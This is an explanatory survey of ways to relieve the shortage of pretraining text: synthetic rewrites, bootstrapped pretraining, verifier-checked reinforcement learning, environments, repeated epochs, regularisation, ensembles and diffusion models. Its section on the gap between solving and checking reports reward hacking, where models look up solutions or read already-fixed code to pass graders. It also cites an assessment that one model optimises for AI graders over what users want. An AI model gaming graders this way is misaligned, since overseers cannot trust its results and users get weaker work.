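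Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model of a corpus as a network. Entities are points, and each relationship stated in the text is an arrow between two points. Ordinary training teaches only the stated relationships. EntiGraph picks two entities and writes out the connection if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. If one chapter relates A to B and another relates B to C, the synthetic text can relate A to C.

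This model implies a limit on what synthetic text can add. In a large random network with an average of λ arrows leaving each entity, chains connect a share (1 − ρ)² of all possible pairs, where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). For example, with 1,000 entities and three arrows from each, the text directly states 0.3% of the possible relationships. Since ρ is about 0.06, chains connect about 88% of the pairs. Synthetic text could teach a language model those relationships, but not the other 12%, which nothing in the corpus implies. Real relationships do not combine as neatly as the model assumes, but the formula closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens and predicts that the gains will eventually level off.

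The generator made some mistakes. In a sample of 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text, the researchers judged about half to be subjective. The source documents supported 94% of the rest. The method also worked on a much smaller corpus of 15 technical lectures (about 124,000 tokens), raising accuracy on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%.

### Learning to write one document from another

EntiGraph taught a model the contents of a few hundred documents. To continue scaling, developers would need synthetic text that improves a model's general abilities, and no better model exists to write it for the strongest one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tested whether a model trained on the same corpus as the student could write useful training text for it.

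Their method relies on connections between documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. Ordinary pretraining treats them as separate texts and largely misses the connection. The procedure has three steps:

1. A small embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers pair documents with similar numbers and discard near-copies.
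2. They take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. They give this generator random documents from the corpus, collect what it writes, and pretrain a new model on the human and synthetic text together.

The generator does more than paraphrase. Given a customer's notes on coffeehouses in San Diego, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's. Yang and colleagues think the generator first infers the idea that two related documents share, then writes something new about it. Ordinary pretraining never directly trains a model to do this.

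They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model at two scales. In the smaller experiment, each model trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline model repeated 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times. The bootstrapped model used the same human text 12.5 times and 75 billion synthetic tokens once. A third model, the "oracle", used 200 billion distinct tokens of human text. In the larger experiment, each model trained on a trillion tokens. The baseline and bootstrapped models had 50 billion tokens of human text, and the bootstrapped model also used 125 billion synthetic tokens. The oracle used 482 billion distinct human tokens about twice each.

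The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests and perplexity on a collection of web pages. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better.

| | Baseline | Bootstrapped | Oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, smaller experiment | 47.66% | 49.98% | 53.20% | 42% |
| Accuracy, larger experiment | 55.35% | 56.19% | 57.08% | 49% |
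| Perplexity, smaller experiment | 5.74 | 5.21 | 4.72 | 52% |
| Perplexity, larger experiment | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.39 | 17% |

The accuracy results suggest that synthetic text provided nearly half the benefit of much more human text, and that this share did not shrink at the larger scale. Measured by perplexity, however, the share fell from about half to a sixth. Yang and colleagues note that most measures were levelling off in the larger experiment, where even the oracle improved little. With differences this small, one run of each kind is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. In the dissertation, which also covers a 6-billion-parameter model, Yang reports closing up to 60% of the gap to the oracle.

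Adding more synthetic text did not always help. In the larger experiment, 125 billion synthetic tokens gave better results than 250 billion on nearly every test. An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the human documents. The bootstrapped models improved despite these errors, and a generator trained on more human text made fewer of them.

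The researchers trained all three models on the same number of tokens, but the bootstrapped model took more compute in total. Its generator started from the finished baseline model, so it needed two full pretraining runs as well as the computation for finding pairs and writing text. In the smaller experiment, they also trained a model with 6 billion parameters on the repeated human text, which takes about twice the compute of the baseline. Its average accuracy was 2.69 points above the baseline's, compared with 2.32 for bootstrapping, though bootstrapping did better on two of the three perplexity tests. At that scale, a developer could have gained about as much by using the extra compute to train a larger model. Yang and colleagues expect the two approaches to work well together.

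### Ruling out a better-informed generator

A generator may have made existing information easier to learn or added knowledge of its own, and some experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

The main EntiGraph experiment cannot show whether Llama would have gained as much from synthetic text it wrote itself, because GPT-4 wrote the text. GPT-4 scored lower from memory than Llama did after training, so GPT-4 did not simply pass on answers it already knew. But GPT-4 is a much stronger reader than Llama, and its explanations may have included background knowledge and interpretations that Llama could not have produced.

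In the dissertation, Yang therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a generator about as capable as the student. After 334 million synthetic tokens, the student still scored above GPT-4's 51.30%, a gain of at least 11.8 points. Its accuracy was lower than with text from GPT-4 Turbo but rose at the same rate as the data grew. The stronger generator helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. The Llama generator may still have added some outside knowledge, because it was a newer model that had also been through post-training, while the student was a base model.

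Bootstrapped pretraining comes closer, because the generator trains only on the corpus that the student also trains on. The remaining outside influence is the embedding model that pairs the documents, a Qwen model trained on other data. It provides only a rough measure of which documents are related, so it probably adds little. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing it with the 3-billion-parameter model's own internal representations, which would remove this influence, but they left that for future work. They also chose the amount of synthetic text using the same tests on which they reported their results, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

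Experiments with invented facts and simulated worlds provide the strictest controls. The people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies were invented, so no generator could have had outside knowledge of them, and the cellular automata used no human data. These experiments show that varied wording and computation can help by themselves, though the settings were much simpler than the web.

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of bootstrapping to a weakness in the transformer, the standard design for language models. A model that could relate two documents it had read separately would not need a third document to state the connection. The gains therefore depend on how many such connections current models miss, and better training methods could achieve some of the same gains without synthetic text.

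## The view that checked answers and environments are new data

A model that generates text from a corpus has no independent way to check its conclusions, however thoroughly it works through the material. Some researchers think verifiers can provide that check. If a model attempts a problem a hundred times and a proof checker accepts one attempt, nobody may have written that proof before, and the model might not have been able to identify it without the checker. On this view, the supply of training data depends more on how many tasks people can set and check than on how much they have written.

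### The generate-and-check loop

The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer collects tasks, each with a way to check the answer.
2. The current model makes many attempts at every task, often 64 or 128.
3. The verifier scores each attempt.
4. The developer trains the model on the results, so that it produces successful attempts more often.
5. The improved model tries again, and the developer replaces tasks it now solves easily with harder ones.
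6. The developer adds successful attempts to the training text of the next model.

A developer can train the model to predict a successful attempt as if it were ordinary text. The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a training program compares attempts at the same task. In a simple version, the program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, scoring 1 while the others score 0, the average is 1/64, so the difference is 63/64 for the success and −1/64 for each failure. The program then makes the successful attempt more probable and the others slightly less probable. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

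This loop bears on the shortage of pretraining text because its successful attempts can be reused as training data. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter post in early 2026. They report that developers already use successful attempts in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and that one interviewee expected this use to grow.

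### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

AlphaZero is the best-known precedent. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates which side is winning. Before each move, a search program follows the most promising suggestions several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

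*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that the program examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million. The difference gives a measure of how much AlphaZero's network had learned. Earlier programs had mostly relied on methods designed for a single game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that one program could be both general and strong.

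In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the player, so the result of a game stays uncertain, and therefore informative, at every level of skill. Most tasks lack this advantage. The rules of a game also supply a starting position. Mathematics has neither an opponent nor a single starting position, so somebody has to provide problems of suitable difficulty.

DeepMind's AlphaProof is an attempt to apply the same method to mathematics. It searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. DeepMind pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on some 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Another model translated about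 a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, producing around 80 formal versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network trained on the results that Lean accepted. Even a bad translation was useful, because the system could learn from disproving a false statement.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove fell steadily, and its results improved on competition problems kept out of its training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. Together with a separate geometry system, it matched the score of a silver medallist, although it needed days of computation.

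AlphaProof depended on far more human material than AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of its games. But AlphaProof needed only the statements of its million problems and found the formal proofs itself. Questions are easier to collect than worked answers, so this method produces much more training data from the same amount of human text.

### Environments and tasks in 2026

To apply the loop outside mathematics, laboratories build or buy environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the files, programs or web pages they affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a software repository, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs the test suite. In another, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website. Mathematics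 and coding came first, but the interviewees saw rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

Most interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

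Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task in each training run, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task. Five runs would use 160 million tokens and cost $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and uses the figure to argue that developers should pay for good ones, so the estimate may be high.

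At those rates, 100,000 tasks would yield 16 trillion tokens of attempts and cost $240 million in computation plus $20 million to $200 million in task writing. Many of the attempts would fail or nearly repeat others, so the tokens would be worth much less than the same amount of fresh text. Still, a fairly small number of human-written tasks can use a lot of compute.

Spending has grown quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026), citing another report by The Information, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to those experts. Mercor bought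 the start-up Deeptune in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

Developers still buy records of people at work. Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang (2026), in an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, report prices of up to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for one that covers a complete piece of work.

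People are also the main constraint on supply. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to recruit experts but hard to manage them and check their work. One worried that contractors would use language models to do it. These difficulties support Javed's point that the supply of experts limits synthetic data, although a model can make hundreds of attempts at each expert's task.

### The gap between solving and checking

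The loop works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A program can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, while solving the puzzle can take a long search. A simple checker can then select answers far better than the generator usually produces. The difference in difficulty is much smaller for a historical essay, because judging the argument takes nearly as much knowledge as writing it.

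Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter more as tasks get harder. Let c be the share of attempts that are correct. If the checker accepts all of those and also a share f of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted attempts that are correct is

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

If half the attempts are correct and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, 99% of the accepted attempts are right. If only 1% of attempts are correct, the same checker produces a training set that is about half wrong. Getting back to 99% would require a checker that passes only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

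Repeated training makes the problem worse, because it makes a model produce more of whatever the grader accepts, including tricks that earn the reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model may look up the solution online or read a later version of the software that already contains the bug fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. One said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

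Even well-known graders can be faulty. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantive flaws in 59.4%. It is much harder to get a wrong proof past Lean, because a small core program checks every step. But Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

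### What filtering adds and what it costs

The effect of a perfect checker has a simple mathematical form. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let a be the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that pass. Among the accepted outputs, the probability of x is

p(x | accepted) = p(x) / a

and it is zero for every output that fails. Each acceptable output has become 1/a times as probable, so the filter adds log₂(1/a), or −log₂ a, bits per kept sample.

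A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If a fraction a of attempts passes the check, each kept token takes about 2N/a FLOP to generate. The figures in the table exclude the checker's compute and are calculated assuming that failed and successful attempts are equally long.

| Acceptance rate | Bits added per kept sample | FLOP to generate each kept token | Compared with training on it |
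|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4N | 0.7 times |
| 10% | 3.3 | 20N | 3.3 times |
| 1% | 6.6 | 200N | 33 times |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2,000N | 333 times |

Each tenfold drop in the acceptance rate adds only 3.3 bits per accepted answer but requires ten times as many attempts to get one. The bits are also an upper limit on what the model learns about the task. Some may reflect something trivial, such as the answer's format, and the model learns nothing from a verdict it could have predicted.

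A proof checker's verdicts follow from rules people have already written down, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from them. They are new only to a model that could not reliably work them out, much as AlphaZero's games were new to weaker players. A laboratory result would be new even to the ideal reasoner because it comes from outside the corpus. Li and colleagues' criterion for an open pipeline covers both cases, but only the experiment can add facts that human text does not imply.

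If none of the model's attempts pass the check, there is nothing to train on. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success, but at 0.1% the chance is 6%. Developers can still include some tasks that the model always fails, because it may learn to solve them after training on easier ones. They may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

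To solve a hard problem, AlphaProof can generate many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before returning to the original. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one chip, but it took up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes rare successes common.

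The compute needed to generate checked answers limits how much human text they could replace. A run that spends 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter trains a 2.9-trillion-parameter model on 58 trillion tokens. If a model of that size generated the whole corpus and only 1% of its output passed the checks, generation would take 33 times as much compute as training. Generating just one trillion accepted tokens would take more than half the training compute. A 100-billion-parameter generator would reduce that to 2%, provided that it solved the tasks equally often. Developers can also reuse accepted answers to train several models. They could therefore generate part of a pretraining corpus this way, but replacing most of it would require much higher acceptance rates or much smaller generators.

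### Ord's argument about scaling

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using about 100 times more compute to answer each question raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The charts use logarithmic scales, and the training trend is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 model showed a similar trend, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

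Ord compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Earlier research suggested that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times more thinking compute and, by Ord's rule, 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 seemed to have reached equal amounts in July 2025, and Ord expected that the other leading companies could make at most one more tenfold increase without greatly raising their total compute.

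Another of Ord's essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), suggests a reason. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and the model may have to write 10,000 to a million tokens to get it. Pretraining provides about three bits per token, or 30,000 to 3 million times as much. A result provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% pass rate, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, mostly from the rare successes. Ord acknowledges that the comparison may matter less than it seems to, since one bit about whether the model completed a task can be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment.

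Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit comes from longer reasoning but considers the 10,000-fold estimate weakly supported. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, which contain few data points. In a separate, smaller-scale study, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

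In a forum discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, one reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency cannot explain a shallower slope, because it would shift the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Ord conceded the point and suggested that attempts growing longer during training might explain part of the slope. If their length grows steadily, 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many training steps.

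Another reader argued that reinforcement learning raises the level a model can reach with any amount of thinking, so more thinking cannot simply replace it. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that users then have to pay for that reasoning every time they run the model.

The reply to Ord that matters most for the data shortage is a participant's estimate that natural text would run out for training runs of around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, while reinforcement learning could keep using more compute. Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining that has plenty of fresh text. A developer without that text has to compare reinforcement learning with larger models, repeated text and rewrites, and even a poor return may be the best available. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL environments and RL for science* that major gains were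 coming from increasing reinforcement learning compute and that laboratories were concentrating on it. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on each stage, so outsiders cannot tell how far Ord's rule still holds.

### Subjects without a reliable verifier

A more basic objection is that most subjects have no equivalent of a proof checker. A test suite can show that a program works, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that some passing solutions are better designed than others, a difference the tests cannot detect. For legal advice, history or strategy, there may be no test at all.

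Developers often use rubrics for such tasks. An expert lists the requirements for a good answer, and a model checks each one. For a legal memo, the list might include identifying the filing deadline and citing the relevant statute. Ten separate yes-or-no items could provide up to 10 bits of information, compared with one for a single yes-or-no verdict. But an expert has to write the requirements, and the model may reward an answer that only appears to meet them.

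Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes this kind of behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that the model can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's assessment of a finished model and does not show how OpenAI trained it.

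Decisions that nobody can score at the time can sometimes be checked later, as long as the task eventually has a measurable result. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses records of long tasks in which an agent had to choose between two directions, and labels the better choice by its outcome. A model trained to make such choices showed better judgment on unfamiliar tasks, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

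### Whether skill from checkable subjects carries over

The lack of verifiers would matter less if training on mathematics and code improved everything else. AlphaProof's skill carried over to unfamiliar problems, but only within formal mathematics. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them improves other abilities less than training on other kinds of tasks does. Some developers look for groups of tasks that draw on common skills, hoping that practice on one will help with the others.

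Ord suspects that reinforcement learning teaches the chosen subjects in depth but adds little breadth. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. But those systems had no pretraining on human text, whereas a language model starts with general knowledge that a new skill can build on. Li and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable judge gives some support to this objection, because the improvement extended to unfamiliar tasks.

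Strong benchmark results don't guarantee broad competence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation would expect of an employee. This is consistent with limited transfer, but it is weak evidence for it because the comparison does not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training.

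### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to investigate is a good test of the objection, because a researcher may not know for years whether the choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for judgements they felt strongly about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, and estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

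The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%. Nearly all the other models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest at general agent tasks. Progress in checkable subjects had not visibly improved their ability to judge research proposals.

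Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such cases, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A consistent bias like this would be a serious fault in a grader, because training would reinforce it. Even if its errors were random, a judge that is right 60% of the time would provide only about 0.03 bits of information per comparison, roughly an eighth as much as one that is right 77% of the time.

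The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers could discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, while the models had to judge from the text alone. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the test allowed enough resources for a considered opinion. The sample is also small, and human preferences may not correctly predict which research would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard and a much larger sample. It gave AI agents the literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers the same communities published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human work. The agents were better at identifying the directions a field would take than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers pursued. Comparing proposals with later papers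 avoids the need for a panel of judges, but a grader built on this comparison would reward conventional choices and might reject a good idea that nobody else had.

Better graders may eventually narrow these gaps, but they cannot supply facts about events that nobody has recorded. If a village council kept no minutes of last night's meeting, someone would have to ask a person who was there, because no proof checker, rubric or simulated environment could identify the accurate account among many plausible ones.

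## The view that human text can be stretched without much synthetic data

Until recently, developers had little reason to get the most out of human text. They trained on most of it once or a few times, with settings chosen for plentiful data, and discarded most of the web pages they collected. Some researchers therefore expect that better use of human text can sustain scaling for some time, with synthetic data as a supplement. Developers could repeat the text more often, change how models train on it, filter it less strictly and add material they have not yet used.

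### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest option is to train for more epochs, or passes over the same text. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure the benefit. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

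They also fitted a formula for how the value of repetition declines. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra epochs, the repeated text is worth as much as this many fresh tokens:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Each further epoch on the same text adds about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs are worth as much as one epoch on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 times the original text.

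In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law, based on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters trained for up to 16 epochs:

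L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The term with B treats every repeated token as fresh, and the last term subtracts from that benefit. This penalty grows with extra epochs and model size, and shrinks with more distinct text. P is a constant that depends on the training method. In a more detailed version that fits the results better, each extra epoch does more harm than the last.

For 250 million tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives an optimum of 500 million parameters and 7 epochs, while the detailed version of the new formula gives 700 million parameters and 5 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity (22.9 versus 23.9).

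Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. In their main experiment, with models of up to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This works out to 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 9.6 at 200. When they projected the best use of compute on a fixed corpus, the loss stopped improving near this point, whether the extra compute went into a larger model or more epochs.

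Epoch AI's projected run for 2028 would already be close to that limit. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 408 trillion tokens, or roughly four epochs of 100 trillion distinct tokens. Applying a formula from such small models to a run of that size is speculative, but the result suggests that repetition alone cannot delay the shortage for long.

Many large models may tolerate even less repetition because of their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, which saves compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Small dense models could repeat their data eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models using the same compute began to degrade at four repetitions. At 32, they did worse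 than the dense models. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those that were inactive for a given token.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. One common form is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. With fresh text, the stronger setting made models slightly worse, so developers with plenty of data had little reason to use it. But with 500 million distinct tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, the stronger setting lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 16.6.

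Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model can be trained on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. Under standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest they reached was 3.75. With suitable regularisation, including a weight decay about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

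They did better with ensembles, which train several models separately and combine their predictions. With no limit on the number or size of the models, they estimated a loss of 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated similar gains for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

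In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reached a larger figure by saving many versions of a model during training, teaching each version partly from the one before and combining their predictions. With 1.8-billion-parameter models and 100 million tokens, they matched a standard baseline that used 12.9 times as much text. A plain ensemble had already matched a baseline that used about 10 times as much.

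These methods need far too much compute to apply directly at the frontier. Kim and colleagues' five models had 7 billion parameters in total, or 35 for every token of distinct text. At the same ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require 3,500 trillion parameters. Training that many parameters for even one epoch would take 2.1 × 10^30 FLOP, about 40 times as much as the run projected for 2028, and Kim and colleagues used many epochs. A frontier developer could run only a milder version, with smaller gains.

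An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member processes each request. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by having an ensemble of eight models write text, then training a single small model on that text and the original corpus. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The approach that needed the least compute per request therefore relied on synthetic data.

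### Diffusion language models

Some researchers think diffusion language models would learn more from repeated text than ordinary, autoregressive models do. An autoregressive model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, even when a passage is repeated. A diffusion model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. Because the hidden tokens change from one epoch to the next, the model has to make different predictions each time it sees the same passage.

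Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to diffusion models and estimated the constant at about 500 instead of 15. With 100 million distinct tokens, their best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and their best autoregressive model for 50. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model with 500 million distinct tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code, and it overtook an autoregressive model trained under the same conditions. However, earlier studies found that diffusion models could need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models when each token appeared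 only once.

Both comparisons may have underestimated autoregressive models by giving them too little regularisation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two were roughly equal.

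In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion by training 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six tests and the ordinary autoregressive model 46.8%. An autoregressive model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, scored 51.3%.

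Randomly hiding tokens still seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on both complete passages and copies with some tokens hidden. Adding these copies to training that already used strong weight decay lowered the loss at every size, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest model. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

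### Better text or more of it

Better selection of human text has already produced large gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate these gains from those due to better model design and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public text corpus, then trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

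At 10^19 FLOP, the newer corpora cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so the newer corpora helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

Patel and Han doubt that the comparison holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from careful data selection, while a large one may be able to learn from nearly everything. They also point out that many advances in model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure.

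The experiment also provides little evidence about scarcity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 corpus contained. The experiment therefore shows that better text saves compute, but not that better selection can make up for a lack of text. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can expand a corpus without harming performance. If it cannot, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, since there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed body of text.

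Strict filtering may waste text that large models could use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions, one of which kept only 2.1% of the sample. Small models did better with filtering, but the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped large models, probably because the words still showed which subjects belonged together.

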